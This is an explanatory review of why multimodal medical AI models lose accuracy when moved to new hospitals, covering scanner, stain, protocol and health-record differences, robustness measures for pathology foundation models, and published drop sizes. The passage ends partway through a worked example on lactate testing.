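# Why multimodal medical AI models lose accuracy at new hospitals, and what adaptation methods have achieved

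## Models, hospitals and how a drop is measured

A biomedical multimodal model predicts a diagnosis or an outcome from several kinds of data about the same patient. Each kind is called a modality. Examples include chest X-rays, laboratory values, doctors' notes and electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity). Developers usually train such a model on patients from one or a few hospitals, called the source hospitals, and hope to use it elsewhere. Its predictions often get worse at a new hospital, called the target hospital. The cross-hospital drop is how much a performance measure falls between source patients kept out of training and target patients.

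Researchers have traced the drop to differences in scanners and other equipment, in patients, and in how doctors label disease. They have also traced it to features that predicted the outcome in the source data for reasons unrelated to illness. They have tried many remedies, ranging from those that need nothing from the target hospital to those that need thousands of its labelled records. Much of the evidence comes from single-modality models, mostly for images, and a result for an X-ray model may not hold for one that also uses ECGs and notes.

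### From patient to prediction

When a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath, staff may take a chest X-ray and an ECG, send blood to the laboratory and type a note within an hour or two. The hospital stores the measurements, orders and notes in its electronic health record (EHR). A multimodal model combines the X-ray, ECG, blood results and note to estimate, for example, the patient's risk of dying in hospital.

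The four inputs are different kinds of data. An X-ray is a grid of brightness values, a standard ECG is twelve voltage traces, the laboratory results are a list of numbers with many gaps, and the note is text. Each therefore goes first through an encoder, a neural network that turns one kind of input into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that represents that input for the rest of the model.

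*Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs* (Liu, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system very close to this example, built from the records of a single Boston hospital. The system splits the X-ray into patches, the ECG into short stretches of time and the note into word fragments, and passes each to its own fixed, pretrained encoder. A small learned module compresses the output for each modality into eight embeddings. The main network reads the patient's record as a sequence of coded events, and at each event it can draw on the embeddings of any X-ray, ECG or note with an earlier time stamp. Without that rule, a scan taken after the patient deteriorated could leak into the prediction. To estimate the risk of death in intensive care, the network generates twenty random continuations of the patient's record, and the predicted risk is the share that contain a death.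 Most models instead directly compute one number between 0 and 1 for each outcome.

Combining modalities is called fusion, and Muneer, Waqas and colleagues (2026), in *From classical machine learning to emerging foundation models*, classify fusion methods by the stage at which they combine the data. Early fusion concatenates the features of all modalities, [x₁ | x₂ | … | xₘ], and trains one model on the result. This model can learn fine-grained interactions, but its input is very wide, which makes overfitting more likely, and a missing X-ray leaves part of the input empty. Intermediate fusion first computes an embedding hᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) for each modality and then trains another network on the embeddings together, as Liu and colleagues did. Late fusion uses a complete model for each modality, ŷᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ), and merges the predictions with a simple rule such as an average, so it handles a missing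 modality well.

The drawback of late fusion is that it loses any information carried only by the combination of inputs. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two measurements. Each has the same bell-shaped distribution in both disease states, so neither can distinguish the states on its own. But the two measurements tend to rise and fall together in one state (correlation +0.8) and move in opposite directions in the other (−0.8). A rule that uses both measurements jointly is wrong about 20% of the time, while a rule that receives only the two separate probabilities, which are always 0.5, is wrong 50% of the time.

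A more recent design uses a language model to fuse the inputs. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a system for emergency patients that does not use X-rays. Encoders convert the ECG and 470 structured variables, such as laboratory values and vital signs, into embeddings. A further layer converts each embedding into eight "soft tokens", lists of numbers in the format the language model uses internally for words, and inserts them into a written question about the patient. The predicted risk is the probability the model gives to the answer "Yes". One trained model handles 1,443 such questions, most of them about discharge diagnoses.

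### The scores

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the source hospital whose data the developers kept out of training. External validation tests it on patients from a hospital or dataset that the developers did not use to build it. The usual measure for both is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

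AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk does not change it. Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of the outcome. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the outcome. The Brier score reflects both ordering and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not), and lower is better.

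To act on a predicted risk, a hospital has to pick a threshold above which the model flags a patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it also depends on how common the condition is. *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026) reports all three for a model that combines health records with chest X-rays. The model's AUROC was 0.860. At the chosen threshold, its sensitivity was 39%, its specificity 83% and its positive predictive value 24%. With a different X-ray encoder, AUROC was almost the same, at 0.858, but sensitivity fell to 30% and positive predictive value rose to 32%.

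A model moved to a new hospital can still order patients well but flag almost none of those with the disease. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained X-ray-only models at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and tested them at Stanford with the thresholds unchanged. One model's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to under 1%. Its AUROC for edema at Stanford was still above 0.82, so anyone who checked only AUROC would have judged the transfer successful.

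### How two hospitals can differ

Write x for everything the model receives about a patient and y for the outcome. A hospital's patients then follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Training gives the model an estimate of the source's p(y | x), the risk given the data. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when each of the four factors changes while its paired factor stays fixed.

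Covariate shift occurs when p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. Suppose a model trained at a hospital with mostly young patients is used at one in a town with many pensioners. An 80-year-old with the same blood results and X-ray has the same risk in both places, but the model may estimate that risk poorly because its training data included few such patients. A model that estimated p(y | x) perfectly for every kind of patient would still predict the right risks.

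Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), meaning that the same data can have a different outcome or label. For example, the Sepsis-2 criteria were based on signs of inflammation, while the newer Sepsis-3 criteria are based on organ dysfunction, so two hospitals using different definitions can label the same patient differently.

In the second factorisation, label shift means that p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Pneumonia might affect 5% of emergency patients at one hospital and 15% at another, but look the same on an X-ray at both. Since p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y) / p(x), the same X-ray implies a higher risk at the second hospital, so a model trained at the first would underestimate it. Pure label shift doesn't change AUROC, sensitivity or specificity, because they depend only on how the model's scores are distributed among patients with the disease and among those without it.

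That leaves a change in p(x | y), where patients with a given disease produce different data, and acquisition shift belongs mainly here. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add a variable z for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly; the image x is an imperfect measurement of it. If disease affects the image only through the anatomy, then

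p(x | y) = Σ p(x | z) p(z | y), summed over the possible anatomies z.

Acquisition shift is a change in p(x | z), which means the same body is recorded differently because the scanner, resolution or protocol differs. For example, a model trained on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI research scans may have to work on ordinary 1.5-tesla ones. The other factor, p(z | y), changes when the disease shows up differently in the body.

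Acquisition shift also alters p(x), so people can mistake it for covariate shift. Butler and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there give different readings for the same patient. Investigators notice that the input distribution has changed and apply the standard correction, importance weighting, which gives more weight to source patients who resemble the target ones. This barely helps, because the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

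Hospitals seldom differ in only one factor, and Butler and colleagues think joint shifts, in which several factors change together, are more common than not in healthcare. Using several modalities increases the number of possible combinations, because one modality can change while another stays the same. For example, an emergency patient's X-ray might come from a type of portable machine absent from the training data, while the laboratory values arrive as before.

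### What a drop can mean

If a model scores 0.90 at the source hospital and 0.80 at the target, the target's patients may be harder to tell apart, its labels may be noisier or follow another definition, or the model may have relied on something that does not hold outside the source. The 0.10 difference alone is not enough to identify the cause.

Differences in patient mix can explain much of the drop in accuracy at a new hospital. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, used only clinical variables from 10,693 patients at five Dutch heart centres to predict death within 30 days of a catheter-based valve replacement. They trained on four centres and tested on the fifth, leaving out each centre in turn. In four of the five rounds, the Brier score was worse at the left-out hospital. When they reweighted that hospital's patients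 to match the mix at the other four, the gap shrank or vanished in three of those four rounds. In the fourth, most of the gap remained, which points to overfitting or a changed link between patient data and death. Reweighting can only balance what the registry records, so an unrecorded difference, such as in frailty, would also look like a fault in the model.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a similar idea to split a drop in performance into three parts, caused by a larger share of familiar but already hard cases, a changed relationship between inputs and outcome, and cases that were rare or absent in training.

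Differences in labels and patient mix can even make a model score higher at a new hospital. Over the eight findings that both label sets covered, the average AUROC of the X-ray model with the edema problem fell from 0.857 at the source to 0.824 at Stanford. Over ten findings, it rose from 0.829 at the source to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that cleaner labels explain the rise, because a panel of five radiologists labelled the Hanoi films, while software extracted the source labels from written reports. But radiologist panels labelled the Stanford films too, so cleaner labels cannot be the whole explanation. Every Hanoi film was also a postero-anterior view, the usual one for patients who can stand, whereas about 84% of the Stanford films with a recorded view were antero-posterior, the usual one for patients in bed.

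A more direct check is to train a second model on the target hospital's own data and test both models on the same target patients. The raw drop then splits in two:

raw drop = (source score − local model's target score) + (local model's target score − transferred model's target score)

The first bracket mostly reflects how hard the target hospital's patients, data and labels make the task. The second is what the target hospital loses by using the imported model instead of one of its own. If the two hospitals define the outcome differently, the second bracket also includes the effect of that difference, because the local model learns the local definition.

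PRISM averaged an AUROC of 0.909 on Boston emergency patients and, with no retraining, 0.784 on Stanford emergency patients. Gradient boosting, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.823 when Shafiq and colleagues trained it at Stanford. Of the 0.125 drop, 0.039 is the gap between PRISM and this locally trained model. The other 0.086 is hard to interpret because the Boston average covers 1,443 prediction tasks and the Stanford average only 306, and because the Stanford data had a single ECG lead, which the researchers copied into all twelve input channels.

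The result depends heavily on the choice of local model. A small neural network trained at Stanford scored only 0.694, and the imported PRISM looks excellent by comparison. PRISM with further training on Stanford patients reached 0.861, which doubles the apparent loss to 0.077. The results also differ by task. For admission to intensive care, gradient boosting beat the imported model by 0.892 to 0.819, while for diagnoses the imported model was marginally ahead. A local model therefore gives only a lower bound on what is achievable at the target hospital, and that bound is informative only if the model is strong. The Stanford models were trained on 31,239 visits, and a hospital without a sizeable labelled archive cannot make this comparison.

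### How large drops usually are

Most published figures are raw drops, which are ambiguous, and most concern images alone. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies covering 86 algorithms. More than 80% of the algorithms did worse on external data, and 24% did substantially worse (a loss of at least 0.10), according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), found 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison. The average fall was 6%, but individual results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction.

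*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed CT and MRI models published since 2022 and found a median fall in AUROC of about 0.03. Specificity sometimes fell much more. One model for neck fractures kept its sensitivity (85% on source data, 86% on external data), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70% in older trauma patients. The review is weak evidence for a trend because only six studies met its criteria and its main table lists a nasopharynx MRI study under prostate cancer.

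Narrower reviews and single studies suggest that the size of the drop depends heavily on the task. For MRI models that predict the return of prostate cancer, the meta-analysis *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.86 in internal validation and 0.84 in external validation, a difference that chance could easily explain. For mammograms, every model in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* did worse on outside data, by 0.12 on average. The 2026 review *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* describes a voice model whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 and a brain-imaging model that did slightly better at an Indian hospital than in internal validation.

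Fewer figures exist for multimodal models, partly because few studies test both the model and its comparator on data from elsewhere. The audit *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026) estimates that only 20.9% of the newer studies it covered did so. In the Parkinson's review, one fusion model's accuracy fell from 97.5% to about 96% on two outside datasets. *Saga* (2026), a multimodal cancer model, lost 0.026 to 0.030 on each of three measures at new medical centres. Both losses are small, and closer to the 0.03 median for recent CT and MRI models than to the 0.12 for mammograms.

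## How scanners, stains and protocols change images

Some of these losses start before the data reach a model. Few hospitals set up their imaging machines or pathology laboratories in the same way, so two patients with the same anatomy and disease can produce different images. This is called acquisition shift. Pathology offers the best measurements of it because a laboratory can run one glass slide through five scanners, whereas clinicians would not give a patient five CT scans just to compare machines. All the models tested below take only images as input.

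### X-rays, CT and MRI

The heart's apparent size on a chest X-ray depends on the patient's position. In the standing postero-anterior view, the beam enters through the back and the chest rests against the detector. In the bedside antero-posterior view, the beam enters from the front, so the heart lies farther from the detector and looks larger. A model trained mostly on standing patients may therefore mistake a normal heart in a bedside image for an enlarged one. The X-ray machine's software also adjusts contrast and sharpens edges, with settings that differ between manufacturers and hospitals.

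A CT scanner measures X-ray absorption from many angles, and software reconstructs cross-sections from the measurements. A filter called the kernel sets the trade-off between sharpness and noise. A sharp kernel shows the fine structure of the lung but makes soft tissue look grainy. One machine can offer many kernels. *A BEMD-Based Quaternion Filtering Approach Sharp-to-Soft Kernel CT Image Conversion* (2026) uses images from a single Siemens scanner with eight kernels, from smooth to medium sharp. Lowering the dose also adds random noise, because the scan uses fewer X-ray photons. Noise is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the dose, so a scan at a tenth of the usual dose is about three times as noisy.

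Hospitals tend to change several of these settings together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the public collection behind *RIQE* (2026), a method for scoring the quality of CT images, the Siemens chest scans have a sharp kernel and 1.5 mm slices, while most of the GE chest scans have a standard kernel and 1.25 mm slices. Abdominal scans from both manufacturers have 5 mm slices, and pixel width ranges from 0.55 to 0.98 mm across the collection. If a model did worse on the GE chest scans, researchers could not tell from these data whether the manufacturer, the kernel or the slice thickness was responsible.

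A phantom, an artificial body that stays the same from scan to scan, avoids this problem. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) provides phantom scans from 13 scanners by four manufacturers, at five doses between 1 and 14 milligray. The images were reconstructed in up to three ways, depending on which methods each scanner had: filtered back-projection (the classical formula), iterative methods and deep learning. One older Philips machine, for example, contributed 20 image series at each dose, half classical and half iterative. Since the object is the same, the differences between images come from the scanner, its settings or random noise. But a phantom cannot represent the variety of real patients, so such data are better for measuring how much images change than how many diagnoses a model would then get wrong.

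MRI has the additional problem that its brightness values have no fixed unit. CT puts water at 0 and air at −1,000 on every machine. In a basic MRI sequence (spin echo), the brightness of a tissue is proportional to

ρ (1 − e^(−TR/T1)) e^(−TE/T2)

Here ρ is the density of hydrogen in the tissue, and T1 and T2 are the times over which its magnetisation recovers and fades after a radio pulse. The hospital chooses TR, the time between pulses, and TE, the delay before the measurement. At 1.5 tesla, the brain's white matter has a T1 of about 0.65 seconds and its grey matter about 1.1 seconds. With these values and a TR of 0.5 seconds, the first bracket makes white matter 47% brighter than grey matter. With a TR of 2 seconds, the difference is only 14%. T1 also lengthens as the magnetic field gets stronger, so a 3-tesla scanner can give different contrast with the same timings.

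### From tissue to slide

A pathology image takes more steps to produce. After a biopsy, the laboratory fixes the tissue in a preservative, usually formalin, cuts a very thin section and stains it. The standard stain is H&E, in which hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple and eosin turns most other structures pink. A slide scanner then photographs the section at high magnification to make a whole-slide image. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, list the main differences between sites. Laboratories differ in fixation, section thickness, staining procedure and reagent batch, and scanners differ in colour response, resolution, compression and post-processing.

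Staining is simple enough to describe with a formula. A pixel's optical density is OD = −log(I/I₀), where I is its brightness and I₀ is the brightness of the light source. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, split this density into the contributions of the two stains and a remainder:

OD ≈ i_H s_H + i_E s_E + i_R s_R

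Each s is a stain's apparent colour, given as three numbers for red, green and blue, and each i is the amount of that stain on the slide. Because the formula separates colour from amount, researchers can measure each or change one without changing the other.

Schoenpflug and colleagues applied it to PLISM, a public dataset with sections of 46 human tissues in all 91 combinations of 13 staining protocols and seven slide scanners. The amount of hematoxylin varied somewhat more across protocols (average standard deviation 0.56) than across scanners (0.47). The angle between the two stain colours, which shows how distinct they look, varied more across scanners (3.7°) than across protocols (1.9°). The paper also attributes the amount of eosin mainly to the scanner, but its figures are nearly equal, and the variation is slightly higher across protocols (0.28) than across scanners (0.25). Hospitals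 that agreed on a single staining protocol would therefore still produce images with different colours if their scanners differed.

Staining also varies widely within one collection. In SurGen, a set of bowel-cancer slides, hematoxylin intensity ranged from 0.57 to 3.10. That range is about as wide as the one between the palest and darkest conditions that the researchers picked from PLISM as references (0.68 and 3.22).

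### The robustness index

Most recent pathology systems rely on a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. In pathology, it is usually an encoder that turns small square tiles of a slide into embeddings. Users leave the encoder unchanged and train a small classifier on the embeddings. Ideally, tumour tiles from different hospitals would have similar embeddings, while tumour and normal tiles from the same hospital would have different ones.

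The robustness index measures how close a model comes to this. For each tile, it takes the k tiles with the most similar embeddings, leaving out tiles from the same slide, and counts two kinds of neighbour. SO is the number with the same class but from another centre, and OS is the number with another class but from the same centre. After adding up the counts over all tiles,

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

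The index ignores neighbours that match on both biology and hospital, or on neither, because either factor could explain their closeness. A value of 1 means that the remaining neighbours all match on biology, and 0 means that they all match on the hospital. Here is a made-up example with three tiles and k = 5.

| Tile | Same class, same centre | Same class, other centre (SO) | Other class, same centre (OS) |
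|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Normal tissue, hospital B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 4 |

The index is 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.43, so the hospital influences these neighbourhoods slightly more than the tissue does. The third tile does not affect the result.

An earlier measure has the same name but a different scale. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, January 2025) divided the number of neighbours of the same class by the number from the same centre. Neighbours that match on both are included in both numbers, so the example gives (8 + 3) / (8 + 4) = 0.92. For a given set of neighbours, this ratio is above 1 exactly when the fraction is above 0.5, so a value of 0.9 is good for the fraction but poor for the ratio.

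### What the index shows

De Jong and colleagues tested ten public foundation models on 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five centres, with k = 50. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest published ratio, at 0.74. A simple classifier identified the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99% accuracy, compared with 83% for the cancer type. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 got a tile wrong, the closest misleading neighbours came from the tile's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with about 20% expected if the centre had no influence.

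*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work into a public benchmark, PathoROB, which uses the fraction as its index. *Nature Communications* published the final version in June 2026. The benchmark has about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes. The researchers tested 20 foundation models on it. They could identify the centre from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of them work. The models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on the index, out of a possible 1, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025).

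These differences can affect a diagnosis. In one PathoROB test, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue. Hospital information in an embedding causes such a mistake only if the classifier uses it, which is most likely when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data.

One weakness of the index is that it leaves out tiles with no informative neighbours, like the third tile in the example. In a July 2026 benchmark, *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens found that only 10–46% of tiles in Camelyon, a dataset of tumour and normal tissue, counted towards the index, depending on the model. Two models' scores can therefore describe different sets of tiles. A model's score also depends on the dataset. Phikon-v2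 scores 0.019 on Camelyon but averages 0.470 over three datasets in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), where further training raised the average for all seven models tested.

Grisi and colleagues propose a margin that exists for every tile. It compares the average distance to the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind:

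margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

A positive margin means that a tile is closer to tissue of the same class from another hospital than to tissue of a different class from its own hospital. If those distances are 0.2 and 0.3, the margin is (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. Virchow2 and CONCH, the two best models on Camelyon, also had a median margin of 0.2. The lowest median among the 20 pathology models was −0.44, and seven models had negative medians.

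Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed this. A nearest-neighbour classifier separated tumour from normal tissue with 93–99% balanced accuracy for all 20 models, and four models with about 97% had margins spanning almost the whole range. But when the researchers trained classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly linked, models with lower margins lost more performance (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets). The rank correlations fell to between 0.64 and 0.85 on centres or cohorts absent from training, as a target hospital would be, where other differences also affect performance.

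### The same slides on five scanners

Patients, laboratories and scanners all differ between centres, so these benchmarks cannot measure how much each contributes. Thiringer and colleagues isolated the scanner's effect by scanning each of 384 breast-cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines from three manufacturers. Two machines were the same model, which provided a control. The team then extracted embeddings with 14 encoders and trained classifiers on a separate public collection to predict tumour grade and the status of three receptors that guide treatment.

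AUROC was broadly similar across scanners, although one scanner had consistently lower AUROC for grade with most encoders. The predicted probabilities were less stable, and for most pairs of scanners, the same slides received systematically higher probabilities on one machine than on the other. The two identical machines agreed almost perfectly in the examples shown. When the average predicted risk for the same patients differs between two scanners, at most one set of predictions can match the true rate. A patient could also score 0.55 on one scanner and 0.45 on the other, and so be classified differently at a threshold of 0.5.

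How often the answers changed depended on the encoder and the task. Agreement between the five scanners, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on the receptor HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on the oestrogen receptor. For one pair of scanners from different manufacturers, a slide's nearest neighbour among the second scanner's images was the same slide 82% of the time with CONCHv1.5 but only 26% with Phikon-v2.

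The stability of an encoder's embeddings across scanners is, on its own, a poor guide to the encoder's quality. Embeddings from an older network trained on everyday photographs changed least between scanners, but only because the network placed all slides close together. It was also one of the two worst encoders for prediction.

Other controlled experiments had mixed results. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) also found scanner bias in foundation models, which it studied in models predicting a gene mutation in lung cancer. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on sarcomas, a group of rare tumours, under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Three were particularly robust to these changes, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

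### Accuracy is a weak guide to stability

Schoenpflug and colleagues tested whether more accurate models are also more stable when staining changes. This would help hospitals choose between models, because they usually know how accurate each one is. The study covered 306 models that detect microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair defect that affects the treatment of bowel cancer. The team trained 300 of them, using three foundation models as encoders, and the other six were public. They used the staining formula to recolour the slides of 738 patients in four ways: paler, darker, with more similar stain colours and with more distinct ones. They defined a model's robustness as the gap between its best and worst AUROC across the original slides and the four altered versions, so a smaller gap is better.

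Across the 306 models, AUROC on the original slides ranged from 0.769 to 0.911, and the gap ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. The correlation between the two was −0.28 (−0.22 in the paper's abstract), so more accurate models tended to be slightly more stable, but accuracy accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in the gap. Ten models combined an AUROC above 0.90 with a gap below 0.03. Altering the slides sometimes improved performance, and 127 models did best on the darker ones. The largest loss, 0.078, came from making the two stain colours more similar.

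Tests that recolour slides may understate the problem, because recolouring does not alter sharpness, compression or the tissue itself. In an August 2026 study of white blood cells, *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva), artificial stain changes barely affected DinoBloom, a foundation model for blood cells, but the model did badly on real images from another laboratory.

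For each of 15 encoders, the researchers trained a simple classifier on one dataset to recognise five types of white blood cell, then tested it unchanged on three others. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each cell type and averages the results, with a maximum of 1. Every encoder scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on held-out source images, but scores on the other datasets ranged from 0.25 to 0.70. The largest version of DinoBloom ranked first on the source data and tenth on images from a Munich laboratory, where its classifier labelled most lymphocytes as neutrophils. The classifiers also remained confident, so the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.004 to 0.35.

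The encoders' source scores were so close to the maximum that the small differences between them could hardly predict the Munich results, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.27. The datasets come from different laboratories with different microscopes, one of them fitted with a smartphone, and may also differ in their patients and in how experts labelled the cells. The drop in scores between datasets therefore cannot be attributed to the scanner alone, though image acquisition is likely a major cause.

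### Whether larger pretraining removes the problem

Foundation models learn from slides from many laboratories, so they might become insensitive to stains and scanners as training sets grow. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* states this expectation but notes that the evidence is mixed. PathoROB gives it some support. Ebbert and Della Corte report a correlation of 0.692 between training-set size and robustness across PathoROB's 20 models. Virchow2 and Virchow have the same architecture, but Virchow2 learned from 3.1 million slides and Virchow from 1.5 million. Virchow2 scores higher on both versions of the robustness index, with 1.2 against 0.93 for the ratio and 0.861 against 0.815 for the average fraction.

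But the larger models are usually newer and differ in other ways. Virchow2, for instance, was trained on images at four magnifications and with a modified training method, so its gain may not come from the extra slides. Phikon-v2 is a clear exception to the trend. Its ratio was lower than the original Phikon's (0.74 against 0.84), although it was trained on 460 million tiles rather than 40 million.

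Virchow2's advantage also disappears in other tests. On the Stockholm slides it was at least as sensitive to the scanner as Virchow, and in the recolouring experiment it was less robust than UNI2-h, which had a much smaller training set. One likely reason is that the tests measure different things. The robustness index measures whether disease or hospital has more influence on which tiles are neighbours. A model can score well on it even if every embedding shifts a little when the scanner changes, which is enough to move a predicted probability across a threshold.

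Ebbert and Della Corte found no gain from Virchow to Virchow2 either. They trained classifiers on eight slides to grade prostate tissue and tested them on a ninth. Accuracy was 50.8% with Virchow and 47.2% with Virchow2. This is weak evidence about transfer between hospitals because the study used only nine slides, all from one hospital.

Variety in the training data may matter more than quantity. CONCH was trained first on about 20,000 slides, far fewer than Virchow2, and then on more than a million captioned images from the medical literature. It matched Virchow2's median margin on Camelyon, and both it and its successor were among the most stable encoders on the Stockholm slides. Thiringer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the diversity of those images. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* also concludes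 that diversity matters more than volume. CONCH performed best overall in that benchmark, but it was not among the top models for prediction on the Stockholm slides.

The training method can also help. H0-mini is a small model trained to imitate the much larger H-optimus-0 and to be less sensitive to changes in image appearance. Its predictions agreed better across the five scanners than the larger model's did, but its probabilities still shifted between scanners.

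Pretraining on pathology images does not guarantee a better index. DINOv2-B, a general model trained on ordinary photographs, scored 0.561 on Camelyon, above 12 of the 20 pathology models, although it was worse than all of them at separating tumour from normal tissue. GenBio-PathFM, the pathology model with the fewest negative margins, still placed 9% of tiles at least as close to the wrong kind of tissue from their own hospital as to the right kind from another hospital.

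## How records, waveforms, notes and molecular data change

An image depends on the machine that makes it. A health record also depends on staff decisions, because a blood test appears in it only if somebody ordered one. The record therefore measures the care a patient received as well as the patient's condition. For laboratory tests,

p(record | patient) = p(tests ordered | patient) × p(results | patient, tests ordered)

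Two hospitals with the same patients and laboratory machines could still produce different records, because what doctors order depends on local habits, staffing and rules. This is also acquisition shift, but it comes from differences in doctors' orders rather than scanner settings. The evidence on records below comes from models that use only structured data, such as vital signs and laboratory values, without images or free text.

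### Codes, units and times

Some differences are only in the units. American laboratories report haemoglobin in grams per decilitre, while Dutch ones commonly use millimoles per litre. A healthy 14 g/dL is 8.7 mmol/L, which a model trained on g/dL would process as clear anaemia. A check for impossible values would not catch the mistake, because 8.7 g/dL is a believable result. It would catch the same mistake with creatinine, a marker of kidney function, because a normal 1 mg/dL is 88 µmol/L and nobody has 88 mg/dL. But if the software deletes impossible values, the normal result would be lost.

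Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Sepsis in Multi-Site, Multi-National Intensive Care Cohorts Using Deep Learning*, merged five intensive-care databases from the US, Switzerland and the Netherlands. They compared each measurement's distribution across databases to catch unit errors, and reduced each variable to one median value per hour. Four databases largely shared a set of 59 vital signs and laboratory values, but the fifth had only 35 of them. Despite this careful matching, the models predicted sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, less accurately on databases they weren't trained on. Across the four similar databases, the average AUROC was 0.847 on held-out patients from the training database, and 0.761 when the team made predictions for each database using models trained on the other three.

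Codes are harder to match than units. The US and Germany use different national versions of the ICD-10 diagnosis codes, and coders choose between codes partly for billing reasons. A model that reads the record as a sequence of coded events, like the Boston system described earlier, has learned nothing about a local code absent from its training data.

The time of a test also gives information about the patient. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round, and an afternoon sample often means that somebody was worried. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour when doctors order a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. A model that learned this pattern would make errors on records from a hospital with a different daily routine.

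### Missing values as a signal

Sicker patients have fuller records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia at three affiliated hospitals. Those with a severe, life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients did. So the absence of a result is informative, and models can use it. *Preserving Informative Presence* describes an early-warning model that achieved an AUROC of 0.831 using age and five vital signs. Adding a flag for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests, without the results, raised the AUROC to 0.849.

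Whether such a flag works at another hospital depends on why doctors there order the test. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) that a lactate order was the first sign of sepsis care in 47% of cases at the University of Michigan. Other hospitals may include lactate in the standard emergency blood panel.

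Suppose two hospitals each see 1,000 patients. In each hospital, 100 patients are severely ill, with a 30% risk of death, and 900 are mildly ill, with a 2% risk. Hospital A measures lactate only when clinicians suspect severe illness, which they do in 80 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones. Hospital B measures it in all the severe cases and 800 of the mild ones.

| Hospital | Lactate measured? | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
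|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 180 | 26 | 14.4% |
| A | No | 820 | 22 | 2.7% |
| B | Yes | 900 | 46 | 5.1% |
| B | No | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |

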